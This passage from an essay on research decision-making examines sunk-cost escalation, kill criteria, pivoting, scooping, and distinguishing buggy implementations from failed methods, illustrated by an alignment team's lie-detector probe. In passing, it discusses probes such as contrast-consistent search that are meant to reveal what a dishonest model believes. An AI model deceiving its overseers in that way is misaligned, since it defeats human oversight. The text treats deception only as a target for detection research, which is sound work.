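Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, found that people can also quit too early. They set a mental budget for a project and track their spending against it. Once they have used up the budget, they may refuse to spend more, even when the next payment would bring in more than it costs. Heath expected people to persist too long mainly when they had set no budget or could not easily track their spending.

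A time-box can cause this error in research. Suppose the lie-detector team reaches week twelve with a clean result two weeks away. If those two weeks are worth more than two weeks on the next project, the team should finish despite its firm plan to stop, because the twelve-week limit was only a forecast of what the project would need.

Past spending can also be useful evidence. Gwern quotes an early version of *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010), which points out that failing to finish a project for a given sum is informative about how much more it will need. In other projects, each payment brings success closer. A large loss can also indicate that outcomes vary widely, which raises the option value of continuing. People with little time left have less chance to recoup what they put into starting something new, so they may be right to stay with what they have.

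McAfee and colleagues conclude that the size of past investment is irrelevant only when the chance of success in the next period, given no success so far, stays constant. That chance changes in opposite directions in the breakthrough model and the staged model, so someone who knows only that a researcher has spent six months on a project and wants to spend a seventh cannot tell whether the researcher is making a mistake.

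Gwern goes further and doubts that sunk-cost behaviour does individuals much harm. People tend to be too optimistic about new projects, so someone who always moved to the most attractive option might never finish anything. Gwern finds convincing cases of harm mostly in large organisations, where decision-makers often don't bear the losses themselves. The point about optimism partly applies to research, because researchers have not yet run into the problems with their next idea. However, it supports persistence only as a correction for overrating new ideas, and a researcher could also correct for that by running a small test of the new idea first.

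Having made one error can also push people towards the other. In *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (2026), Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester asked 126 innovation managers to judge an airbag sensor that was forecast to miss all three of its company's targets. Beforehand, some read that they had earlier backed a product that failed, and others that they had held back a product that a competitor then succeeded with. Those who read that they had been too cautious were more willing to fund the sensor, by about 1.2 points on an 11-point scale. The effect was small to moderate, and both histories were fictional.

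In *Heads or Tails* (2021), the economist Steven Levitt studied people who were undecided about a real choice and had a website toss a coin for them, more than 20,000 times in all. On major decisions, such as whether to leave a job or a relationship, people whose coin came up for change were more likely to make the change. Six months later, they were happier than people whose coin came up for staying. Levitt inferred that people may be too cautious about major changes.

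The coin toss was random, but the participants were volunteers, and the results rely on what those who answered the follow-up reported about their own lives. The participants also faced a close choice, so the study offers some reassurance to a researcher who has been torn for months about leaving a project, but it does not apply to one who has good reasons to stay. It also measured participants' happiness, whereas the value of an alignment project lies mostly in what it does for other people.

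### What reduces escalation

In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways of getting people to respond to bad news about a losing project. One of the most effective was to set minimum targets in advance and change policy if the project missed them. Making a bad outcome less threatening also worked well, as did judging people on how they made a decision instead of how it turned out.

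In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible but failed to replicate the benefit of judging the process. The replication atlas kept by FORRT, an open-science organisation, lists no attempt to repeat the test of minimum targets, so that finding still needs confirmation.

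Preset targets may not be enough to stop people from persisting too long. In the experiments reported in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, senior executives tended to stay committed to failing new products. Having better information or writing their own decision rule at launch did little to change this. Committing at launch to a predetermined rule was more effective, and bringing in a new decision-maker at the time of the decision reduced commitment marginally further. No method removed the bias completely.

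The two studies disagree in a way that matters for kill criteria. Advance targets helped in one, but self-written rules barely helped in the other. People may feel free to reinterpret rules they wrote themselves, which could explain the difference. Nickel and colleagues summarize two experiments by Lee and colleagues (2024), with 208 participants, that are consistent with this. Escalation was highest when people had set their own goal, lower when someone had assigned it, and lowest when they had inherited it. For the lie-detector project, it would be safer to have a colleague set the 0.70 threshold than to leave it to the two people who most want to continue.

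Changing the decision-maker has better support from outside the laboratory. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. Turnover among senior executives predicted larger provisions for loan losses and more write-offs of bad loans. Provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover, so it is less likely that the bad loans drove the executives out.

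An executive may still leave for reasons connected to the bank's condition. Sarkar's *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* avoids this problem by studying chief executives of Indian banks who left because they had reached retirement age. Their successors set aside more money for future defaults and reduced lending. These results show that new chief executives admit losses more readily, but not necessarily that they judge loans better, because they can blame bad loans on their predecessors.

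Dunegan tested the same remedy in a working organisation and found conditional support for making different people responsible for the first decision and later ones. A newcomer can also be swayed by sunk costs, since people respond to other people's as well as their own. In a small research team, an outsider may also know too little to distinguish a bad idea from a broken experiment. A practical compromise would be for a colleague with no stake in the project to lead the review while the team supplies the technical evidence.

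### The evidence for kill criteria

Annie Duke popularized kill criteria in *Quit* (2022). A good criterion combines what Duke calls "a state and a date", and the team writes it down before it has much invested in the answer. The lie-detector team's rule for week six has this form.

Only one component of kill criteria, the minimum target set in advance, has experimental support. That support comes from Simonson and Staw's experiment, in which business students role-played investment decisions. There is no comparable evidence for adding a date, or for combining kill criteria with a *premortem*, an exercise in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. Product on Purpose's *Kill criteria / Tripwires*, a review of the method, found no controlled study comparing Duke's version of kill criteria with an unstructured approach.

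Product on Purpose is probably still too favourable. It calls escalation one of the most replicated findings in decision research, which is hard to reconcile with the recent attempts to repeat Staw's experiment. It also omits the discouraging result for rules that executives wrote themselves.

Product on Purpose's practical warnings are sensible, though. A criterion such as "if it's clearly not working" is useless, because the team will argue about whether the project has met it. A precise number can also mislead by making a guess look like a rule, so Product on Purpose recommends treating many thresholds as a reason to look again. This advice suits the lie-detector project, whose low score has several possible explanations. Some alignment researchers have adopted their own stopping rules, but this is not a controlled test of whether the rules work.

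A more basic limitation is that the experimenters designed the projects to deserve cancellation, so a participant who abandoned every project would have got a perfect score. The results therefore show that some remedies make people stop more often, but not how many good projects those remedies would end. Even the optimal rule in the breakthrough example abandons 25 feasible projects out of 100.

### Should people celebrate cancellations?

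*Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, an anonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the worry that praise for ending projects has gone too far. It cites the warm reception for an announcement that the Center for Effective Aid Policy was closing. Such praise ought to help if people hold on to failing projects partly to protect their reputations. But the author fears it will lead people to treat early setbacks as decisive, especially in fields such as AI safety, where expertise and relationships take years to develop. A project with a 20% chance of success can be well worth pursuing even if it looks like a failure for most of its life.

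Suppose that ten projects each take 1 unit of resources to complete and have a 20% chance of returning 10 units. Completing all ten takes 10 units and returns 20 on average, even though eight typically fail. A community that cancelled all ten at the first bad result would be right about those eight but worse off than if it had completed them all.

A commenter from AIM, an organisation that helps to found new charities, replied that people still keep weak projects running too long. If six charities were founded together, the commenter would expect more impact from closing the weakest two after two years and moving their staff and money to the strongest two. Closing about a third of charities would be roughly double AIM's actual rate at the time. The author answered that moving staff may do less good than moving money, because the jobs they would move to already attract strong candidates. Founders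 could therefore have good reason to continue a project that a funder should drop.

Neither side offers data on what cancelled projects would have achieved. The commenter has seen more closures, but AIM's charities can be compared after two years and many alignment projects cannot, so a one-third closure rate should not be applied to research. Praising good decisions whichever way they go may be fairer than praising only cancellations, since a team that continues after an honest review has done nothing worse than a team that stops. However, this amounts to judging people on process, the remedy that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues could not replicate.

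### How closely the participants resemble researchers

None of the participants in these experiments were alignment researchers. Roth and colleagues found that the sunk-cost effect was particularly strong among students and young people, which suggests that studies of undergraduates overstate how strong it is in older researchers. Familiarity with the type of decision may also reduce the effect. Roth and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Garland and colleagues in which decision-makers who knew the context, oil exploration, showed no sunk-cost effect.

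Teaching people about the sunk-cost fallacy appears to help less. Arkes and Blumer gave their ski-trip question to 61 economics students who had studied sunk costs that semester, and 20 chose the more expensive but less enjoyable trip. Of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics, 22 chose it. Roth and colleagues likewise found no reliable benefit from economic education across the literature.

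Other features of research could make escalation worse. Researchers often choose their own questions, and self-set goals produced the most escalation in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. Weeth and colleagues (2020), as summarized by Nickel and colleagues, found that people escalate more when a project suits their professional outlook, for example when people oriented towards research and development judge an exploratory project. Both findings come from business scenarios, but the conditions they describe are common in research.

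These experiments differ most from research in how clear the bad news is. Participants learned that a rival had a better plane or that a product would miss all its targets. A researcher at week six usually has an ambiguous number and several explanations for it, which leaves more room for optimism. In the breakthrough example, someone who starts with a 34% estimate of feasibility should stop after about four days, while someone who starts at 41% should continue for nearly six weeks. Arkes and Blumer found the same seven-point gap between people who had already invested in the plane and people who had not.

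## Records of scientists who switched topic, failed or were scooped

Most escalation experiments used invented projects, whereas publication, grant and laboratory records cover real scientists, whose decisions affected their careers. But nobody randomly assigned these scientists to switch topic, keep trying or be scooped. Those who switched may have differed from those who stayed, and the records don't show how either group would have done if it had made the opposite choice.

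### Changing topic

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured how far scientists had moved from their earlier work in about 26 million papers published between 1970 and 2020. For each paper, they compared the journals in its reference list with those its author had cited over the previous three years. Scores ranged from 0, for a paper that cited the same journals in the same proportions, to 1, for a paper that cited none of them. Every paper therefore has a pivot size, even if its author's interests had changed only slightly.

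Among papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were in the most-cited 5% for their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest pivots. Hill and colleagues call this decline the *pivot penalty* and also found it in patents.

Selection could explain some of the gap, because scientists may be more likely to change topic when their work is going badly. Hill and colleagues found that the penalty remains when they compare papers by the same person, which rules out fixed differences in talent but not temporary differences. Someone whose old topic has stopped producing results may do worse after a pivot than in her best years, but still better than if she had stayed.

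Outside events provide a better test. The COVID-19 pandemic gave scientists in many fields a reason to change topic that had little to do with how their own research was going. COVID-19 papers were highly cited as a group, but those by scientists who had moved furthest from their earlier work again had less impact. Hill and colleagues also studied scientists who had cited a paper that was later retracted. These scientists moved further from their earlier work than comparable colleagues did, and the impact of their papers fell. Both results make it less likely that the penalty exists only because struggling researchers switch topics more often, although scientists still chose whether to work on COVID-19.

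The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, commissioned a review of an earlier version of the paper. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, quote the reviewer as saying the finding holds across different researchers. The review, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (The Unjournal, 2025), lists several concerns, including the timing of rewards and the limited attention to the benefits of pivoting. These concerns matter for a decision to switch because the first paper in a new area may be poor but make the next five possible. A penalty measured paper by paper would count the first paper's weakness but not its contribution to the later ones.

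The pivot penalty is better evidence about what to work on next than about whether to end the current project. It supports moving to a topic where a team can still use most of its skills and reading. For the lie-detector team, switching to one specific type of lie would be a small pivot by this measure. Switching to the economics of AI regulation would be a large one, and the team's first papers there would probably be weaker.

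### Trying many projects

Zhuo's *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff* uses unusually detailed records of how laboratories divide their effort. The records cover 961,260 experimental trials on 335,553 proteins, all from the Protein Structure Initiative, a $1.3 billion programme that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran from 2000 to 2015. Each project aimed to determine the three-dimensional structure of one protein. A trial consisted of several steps, and a failure at any step meant starting over. About 98% of trials failed.

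Zhuo compared the choices of the four largest laboratories from 2005 onwards with several decision rules. The closest match was an *upper-confidence-bound* rule, which scores each option by how good it could plausibly be instead of how good it looks on average. It is one of the standard strategies for the slot-machine problem behind the Gittins index. In the version that fitted best, the laboratory runs the trials with the highest scores, where

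score = expected reward + √(b/n) − d × (time since the project's last trial)

Here n is 1 for a project's first trial, 2 for its second, and so on. The square root is a bonus for exploring that shrinks as a project accumulates trials. The constant b sets the size of the bonus, and d sets how quickly a neglected project loses its appeal.

*Exploit or Explore?*, an earlier presentation of the study, describes a choice that one laboratory faced in May 2009. Eight trials of a human protein involved in DNA repair had already failed, and a prediction model gave the next one a 6.9% chance of success. The laboratory had never tried the other candidate, a bacterial protein with a predicted chance of 0.12%. The human protein's ninth trial would get a third of the bonus for a first trial. If each structure is worth 1 and we ignore the last term of the formula, the bacterial protein scores higher whenever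 the first-trial bonus is above about 0.10, although its predicted chance of success is nearly 60 times lower.

The laboratories didn't calculate any such score. They said they gave many proteins one trial each and then returned to the important or promising ones. But the formula predicted their behaviour well. When Zhuo fitted it to the early years of each funding phase and applied it to later years, the trials that the laboratories ran received an average probability of 73% to 87%, and the others received less than 1%.

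A good description of what laboratories did is not evidence that they were right to do it, so Zhuo also simulated alternatives. In the 2022 draft of *Exploit or Explore?*, laboratories that never explored produced 51% fewer structures and received 57% fewer citations. The newer version gives results for each laboratory, which are less uniform. The table sets the simulated reward from each laboratory's own rule at 100:

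| Laboratory | Own rule | Never explore | Try each protein once, then never explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Center (California) | 100 | 125 | 128 |
| Midwest Center (Illinois) | 100 | 29 | 57 |
| Northeast Consortium (New Jersey) | 100 | 35 | 54 |
| New York Consortium | 100 | −3 | 63 |

The New York laboratory's figures are unreliable because more than half of its successful trials had missing or misordered dates. At the Midwest and Northeast laboratories, never exploring would have reduced the reward by about two-thirds. At the Californian laboratory, never exploring would have beaten the laboratory's own rule by 25%, and trying every protein once first would have added only a little more. Zhuo cannot explain the difference with data from only four laboratories.

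The simulations also rest on estimates of how often trials that no laboratory ran would have succeeded and how much each structure was worth. Both are hard to check. Zhuo inferred the structures' worth from the laboratories' own choices, so someone with different priorities might rank the rules differently.

Exploring is less useful to someone who can predict what will work. If the laboratories had known every protein's true chance of success, always choosing the trial that looked best would have raised rewards by at least 78%. As Zhuo added random errors to that knowledge, this advantage disappeared outside California, and exploring eventually did better. Alignment researchers have no database of several hundred thousand earlier attempts, so their predictions are probably worse than these laboratories', which favours giving more ideas a first test.

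However, each of these tests was a small part of a laboratory's work and ended in a clear success or failure. A two-month alignment experiment that ends in an ambiguous score takes more effort and is less informative. The laboratories also had no formal point for giving up on a protein, which stayed on the list until a trial succeeded. Their records therefore support running small tests of several ideas at the start, but offer little guidance on when to end a project that is already six months old.

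### Failing repeatedly

In *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) looked for early signs that people or groups who had failed were getting closer to success. They used three sets of records. The first contained 776,721 applications by 139,091 investigators for the R01, a major NIH research grant, and success meant winning the grant. The second covered 58,111 start-ups with venture capital funding, which succeeded if they went public or were sold at a high price. The third covered 170,350 terrorist attacks, which were classed as successful if they killed at least one person. Yin and colleagues counted people and groups as unsuccessful if they made no new attempt for at least five years after their last failure.

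Among those who later succeeded, the gaps between failed attempts became shorter. If the first gap lasts t₁ and the nth lasts tₙ, then approximately

tₙ / t₁ = n^(−γ)

For grant applicants, γ was about 0.35. An applicant whose first gap was 12 months would have a second gap of about 9.4 months and a fourth of about 7.4. The gaps did not shrink this way among those who never succeeded. The two groups already differed by the second gap, although the difference for terrorist attacks was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

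The quality of the attempts followed a similar pattern. Among people with many failures, those who later succeeded and those who did not began with similar scores, but only those who later succeeded did better on the second attempt. Both groups had similar numbers of consecutive failures, so the people who succeeded had not simply tried more often.

Yin and colleagues explain this with a model in which each attempt has many parts, such as the budget and the preliminary data in a grant application. For each part, a person can reuse the best version from the last k attempts or spend time making a new one, which may turn out better or worse. The better the existing version, the less likely she is to replace it. If k is too small, she loses good versions and keeps starting again. Above a threshold, good versions survive, so there is less to rewrite and each attempt is quicker and better. In one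 simulation, people who drew on only their last attempt stagnated, while those who drew on their last two kept improving.

In Scientific American's *Failure Found to Be an “Essential Prerequisite” for Success*, Wang says that the people who failed may even have worked more, but made more unnecessary changes. The evidence for the unnecessary changes is indirect. Yin and colleagues found that successful applicants introduced fewer new subject terms in their abstracts as they went on, but had too few abstracts from unsuccessful applicants to run the same check.

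The timing of the first three failures predicted, with an AUC of almost 0.7, whether a grant applicant would eventually succeed. That is well above chance but too weak to justify stopping. In the main comparison of gaps, successful applicants outnumbered unsuccessful ones by almost three to one. Suppose the same ratio applies here and the predictor's scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups. A cut-off that flagged half of the unsuccessful applicants would then also flag about 23% of the successful ones, who would make up more than half of everyone flagged.

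Selection bias is also a serious problem, because the unsuccessful group consists of people who stopped trying. Some may have slowed down because they were already losing interest or had found other work. Yin and colleagues consider it unlikely that these people were putting their effort elsewhere, because the three occupations require so much commitment. That argument is not very convincing for grant applicants, who often have teaching duties and other projects.

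The pattern could still help with the slow version of the lie-detector project. The team could record the date of each complete attempt, which parts changed and the score. Later attempts that take less time, reuse most of the earlier design and score higher would be some evidence of progress. If every attempt takes as long as the first and replaces most of the design, it would be sensible to review the project.

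But the gaps between attempts can also shrink even if the idea is false. Once the team has written its training code, it can test a hopeless probe in an afternoon. It can also quickly improve its score on a measure that doesn't track the goal. Yin and colleagues studied people seeking any success of a certain kind, such as winning a grant, so an applicant could drop one idea and succeed with another. Their result is therefore better evidence of whether a team is learning from its failures than of whether its central idea is right.

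### Losing a race

Other people's progress can also make a project look pointless. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what scientists lose when they are scooped, using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. Scientists usually deposit a structure there shortly after submitting a paper, and the archive keeps it hidden until about the time of publication. Hill and Stein could therefore find teams that had independently completed the same structure before either result was public. They identified 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, and treated the team whose structure came out second as scooped.

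Scooped papers received 21% fewer citations over five years. Their chance of publication fell by only 2.6 percentage points, from 88%, and their chance of appearing in a top-ten journal fell by 6 points, from 32%. On these estimates, a scooped paper still receives 44% of the combined citations to it and the paper that beat it.

Selection bias is a smaller problem here than in the other studies. Both teams had finished the work, and the order of release was hard to predict. The winners had slightly stronger records, with about 6% more predicted citations, but adjusting for the teams' backgrounds barely changed the estimates.

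Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they would expect if they had just submitted a paper:

| | Scientists' average estimate | Archive data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing if scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Loss of citations if scooped | 59% | 21% |

The scientists were too pessimistic on all three counts, even when Hill and Stein limited the data to projects that most resembled the one in the survey. Someone who considers abandoning a nearly finished paper because a similar one has appeared is therefore probably overestimating the damage.

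In the five years after being scooped, scientists received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and those with at most seven years of publishing experience received 34% fewer. Scooped newcomers were also 12% less likely to publish anything further in the life sciences during that time.

Teams that were scooped while they still had work to do are more relevant to a decision about continuing. Hill and Stein found 1,778 projects whose teams had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. These teams took about 1.4 years longer from data collection to release than teams scooped after depositing. They tended to include more structures in the paper and to write more about what the protein does. They could also use the winner's structure to help solve their own. The extra work did not close their citation gap, which was 28%.

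This sample includes only teams that eventually deposited something, not those that gave up at once. It therefore cannot show whether continuing was better than starting something else, but it does show that a pivot was possible. If another group published a similar lie detector at week six, the two researchers could use it as a baseline and study where it fails. They would have less to build on if newer models had removed the need for the detector.

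### Citations as a measure of value

All of these studies except Yin and colleagues' use citations in at least some of their results, and citations depend on more than the quality of the work. Hill and Stein's races help show this because both teams found nearly the same thing. A team with a strong reputation received 65% of the pair's citations when it beat a lesser-known team, but a lesser-known team that beat a well-known one received only 46%. The journal that published the paper also accounted for nearly three-quarters of the penalty for being scooped. If attention works the same way after a pivot, part of the pivot penalty may arise because the author is unknown in the new area, rather than because the work is worse.

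The scooped paper's 44% share of citations suggests that finishing second is still worthwhile for a researcher's career. But the first paper has already provided most of the benefit to AI safety, unless the second confirms a doubtful result or adds something new. A researcher whose aim is to make AI systems safer may therefore have reason to stop, even if continuing would earn her a respectable publication.

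Rushing to be first can also lower the quality of research. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025) describes a companion study in which Hill and Stein found that scientists deposited the most competitive structures about two months sooner, and that these structures were of lower quality. An alignment team that cuts back on checks to beat a rival may also finish sooner but produce worse work, and others could then build on a safety method that doesn't work.

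### From established sciences to a young field

Structural biology differs from alignment in ways that affect each of these results. A protein has one correct structure, so two teams that solve it have done almost the same work. Two groups that build lie detectors will usually choose different models, training data and tests, so being scooped may harm them less. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never share a paper before a journal publishes it. Machine learning researchers commonly post preprints, so they are more likely to learn of a rival's result while they can still change their own project.

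It is harder to guess how the pivot penalty would change. A young field has less for a newcomer to learn, which should make it easier to move into or within. Hill and colleagues found that the penalty has grown over the past five decades, which would fit this explanation if established fields have become harder to enter. COVID-19 research is the nearest comparison in their data because the topic was new to everyone, and scientists from distant fields still did worse there. But they were joining virologists and epidemiologists with decades of relevant experience, and few alignment topics have specialists with that much experience.

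## Telling a broken implementation from a failed method

Structural biologists can usually tell whether a trial has produced a structure. When a machine learning experiment fails, the method may be unsound, or the researcher may have carried it out badly. How much the failure should lower confidence in the method depends on the chance that this attempt would have succeeded if the method were sound. If that chance is s, and an unsound method never appears to work, a failure multiplies the odds that the method is sound by

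1 − s

Suppose a method has a 30% chance of being sound. A careless attempt might succeed 30% of the time with a sound method, so its failure lowers the estimate only to 23%. If a careful attempt would succeed 80% of the time with a sound method, its failure lowers the estimate to 8%. Someone who would abandon the method if the estimate fell below 15% should try again after the careless failure and stop after the careful one. Even four independent careless failures are weaker evidence than one careful failure, and attempts that reuse the same faulty code are not independent.

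In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt warns against confusing a high-level approach with one particular way of carrying it out. For example, "detect lies from a model's internal activity" is an approach, and testing it requires choosing a layer, a type of classifier, training examples, prompts and so on. Six such choices with five options each give 15,625 versions, and one failed attempt tests only one of them. Many versions will behave alike, so s is not as low as that fraction suggests, but it can be well below 80% even when the code has no bugs.

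### Seeds, code details and tuning

Several of the most careful measurements of these effects come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to run and hop. In one test they ran the same algorithm ten times with identical settings, changing only the *random seed*, the number that fixes chance elements such as a network's starting weights. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed so much that a statistical test gave p = 0.0016. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some will look extreme, so the test shows that five runs can mislead but not how often they do. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), none of the papers that Henderson and colleagues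 reviewed had used more than five seeds.

Choices that sound minor mattered even more. The PPO algorithm scored 2,790 on the hopping task with a small network and 61 with a larger one. The same increase in network size raised another algorithm's score on the running task from 4,198 to 5,579. Three public implementations of a third algorithm, TRPO, scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on the running task with networks of the same size. A researcher who used only the last one would have concluded that TRPO performs poorly.

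PPO is a later refinement of TRPO, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, asked why it performs better. They found nine details in the standard PPO code, such as rescaling rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate, that the original paper barely described or left out. They then tested both algorithms with and without such details, training at least 80 agents for each average:

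| Simulated robot | PPO without details | PPO with details | TRPO without details | TRPO with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,735 | 3,292 | 2,791 | 3,050 |
| Hopper | 2,142 | 2,513 | 2,043 | 2,466 |
| Humanoid | 674 | 806 | 586 | 1,030 |

Adding the implementation details changed the score by up to 557 points, while switching between TRPO and PPO changed it by at most 242. Someone who implemented only PPO's central idea and tested it on Walker2d would have seen no gain over an equally bare TRPO, and might have given up on an algorithm that became a standard tool. They would have been partly right, since most of PPO's advantage came from the details.

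A new method can also look better than it is because its rival was poorly tuned. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retested the LSTM, a 1997 network design that newer designs had apparently overtaken. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On a standard dataset, two of the newer designs had published scores of 65.4 and 62.4. After about 1,500 automatic tuning trials, an LSTM reached 58.3. The newer designs also improved when Melis and colleagues tuned them, but only to 62.2 and 59.7. Retraining with a new seed changed results by roughly 0.4, so the LSTM's lead was probably not luck. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the inventors of one newer design had tuned it more thoroughly than its competitors.

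Borrowed settings can also make a method look worse than it is. On a second dataset, a one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 with settings tuned for the first dataset and 65.9 with settings tuned for the second (lower is better). A team that copies settings from another paper may therefore continue a project that offers no real improvement because the baseline was poorly tuned, or abandon one that does offer an improvement because its own method was.

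These networks were tiny by current standards, but seeds are still a problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook that also covers reasoning models, warns that a single lucky seed is not evidence. In a 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI, random variation between nearly identical language-model training runs was large enough to make a useless method look like an improvement. Neither source gives a figure that other teams could use, so a team has to measure the variation in its own set-up.

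### A bug and a flawed objective

Such trouble ended differently for two safety methods. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes an attempt to reproduce work by OpenAI and DeepMind on learning from human preferences. In that method, a person compares pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour. A network called the reward predictor learns to predict the person's choices, and the agent learns to earn the predicted reward.

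Rahtz planned to finish in three months of spare time but took about eight, partly because of other commitments. A single fault took up a couple of those months. The code normalised images (put them on a standard scale) before the agent saw them but not before the reward predictor did. The fault was hard to spot because the predictor's accuracy looked fine. Rahtz found it after feeding in the difference between successive frames, which improved training much more than it should have. The subtraction had helped by removing the unscaled background.

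Persisting made sense because the method was known to work. If a method has a 95% chance of being sound, a failed careless attempt lowers that only to 93%, so a bug is still by far the most likely explanation. A researcher testing a new idea could lose the same two months to the same bug without knowing whether the method works. Rahtz also found that getting the system to work in a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version. At that ratio, a team that needs two weeks to write its code should allow eight more before it draws conclusions, although the figure comes from one person's project.

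Contrast-consistent search (CCS) had a problem that no debugging could solve. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model knows without relying on what it says or on labelled answers. They took questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and gave the model each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". A probe then read the model's internal activity and gave a probability p⁺ that the "Yes" version was true and p⁻ that the "No" version was. Training minimised the average of

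[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could also make it zero by outputting 0.5 every time, so the other term penalises probabilities near 0.5.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for their bias towards particular answers. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's own answers dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS remained above 80%. These early results gave alignment researchers reason to hope that the method would reveal what a dishonest model really believed.

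*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the objective does not single out truth. For any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. If a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the bracket is h − (1 − (1 − h)), which is zero. One of the two probabilities is also always zero, so the other term vanishes. The probe therefore achieves the lowest possible loss while answering "Yes" to every question with an even number of letters.

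The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on film reviews, where the probe was supposed to tell positive from negative. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, then trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values. Accuracy on the reviews was 50%, no better than guessing, but a substantial number of the probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, a character called Alice gave an opinion of each review, and the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion.

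More seeds or a better optimiser would only have helped CCS minimise its loss, and a probe that tracks Alice's opinion can reach as low a loss as one that tracks the truth. A researcher could keep the probe that best matches known answers, but CCS was meant for cases where nobody has them. The wider research programme of reading knowledge from a model's activity could continue, because Farquhar and colleagues found that the activity still reflected whether the review was positive, though less prominently than it reflected the added word.

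A useful early clue is whether a failed run reached a low training loss. If the loss is still high, the cause may be a bug or bad settings. If the loss is low but the result is wrong, as it could be with CCS, the objective itself may be at fault. This clue is not enough on its own, because in Rahtz's project the reward predictor was accurate throughout and the fault was still in the code.

### A sequence of checks

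A team can raise s by checking its set-up before it interprets a failure. Each check below is most informative once the earlier ones have passed. The examples come from the lie-detector project, whose probe scored 0.84 on prompted lies and 0.55 on the fine-tuned copy.

1. Reproduce a known result. The team runs a published probe on published data, using its own code for loading and scoring. Since others have already shown that the probe works, a much lower score points to the code. Rahtz recommends training an agent with a baseline algorithm before doing anything else. Rahtz also advises against writing one's own reinforcement learning algorithm as part of a larger system, because it then becomes impossible to know which of the two contains the bug.

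2. Overfit a tiny dataset. The team trains on about 20 examples until the system gets all of them right. A model with far more adjustable numbers than examples should be able to memorise them, so if it can't, the labels or the training code are probably at fault. The check takes minutes. Passing it is no evidence for the method, because a linear probe with thousands of inputs can fit 20 examples even if their labels are random.

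3. Run a positive control, a test case where the right answer is known. The team could add "Banana" to every lie and confirm that the probe picks it up. If it misses a signal that obvious, its failure to find lying means very little. The opposite check is to confirm that a probe scores at chance when there is nothing to find. Farquhar and colleagues used probes with random weights as a floor, and other researchers have tested sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activity as a few active units, on random networks.

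4. Measure a ceiling with a component that cheats. Burns and colleagues trained a classifier on the true answers and got 83.7%, which indicated how much room CCS had to improve. The lie-detector team could train a probe on labelled answers from the fine-tuned copy and test it on new questions. A score of 0.90 would suggest that a usable signal exists and that the original training examples were wrong for the job, provided the probe hasn't merely learned to recognise chemistry. A score of 0.57 would suggest that more tuning of linear probes on that layer is a waste of time.

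5. Sweep the main settings. For the probe, these include the layer, the prompts and the strength of any penalty on large weights. The baseline should get as many trials as the new method, and the team should choose settings on different data from the final test. Melis and colleagues found that most settings close to the best one performed almost as well, but that results worsened quickly further away. A coarse search can therefore miss a good region altogether.

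6. Repeat over seeds. This comes last because repeating a faulty experiment reproduces the fault. Rahtz reran some settings that had seemed fine and found that they worked only one time in three. At that rate, a single run would miss a working system 67% of the time, and three runs would all fail 30% of the time. It would take eight runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

Some failures remain ambiguous even after a lot of careful work, as Redwood Research found with its injury classifier. The checks make a failure more informative, but the team still has to estimate s, and it will probably overestimate how careful it was.

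### How many runs a comparison needs

When the outcome is a score, the number of runs needed for each method is roughly

n ≈ 16σ²/d²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Setting d equal to 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives 15.7σ²/d², which rounds to the formula above.

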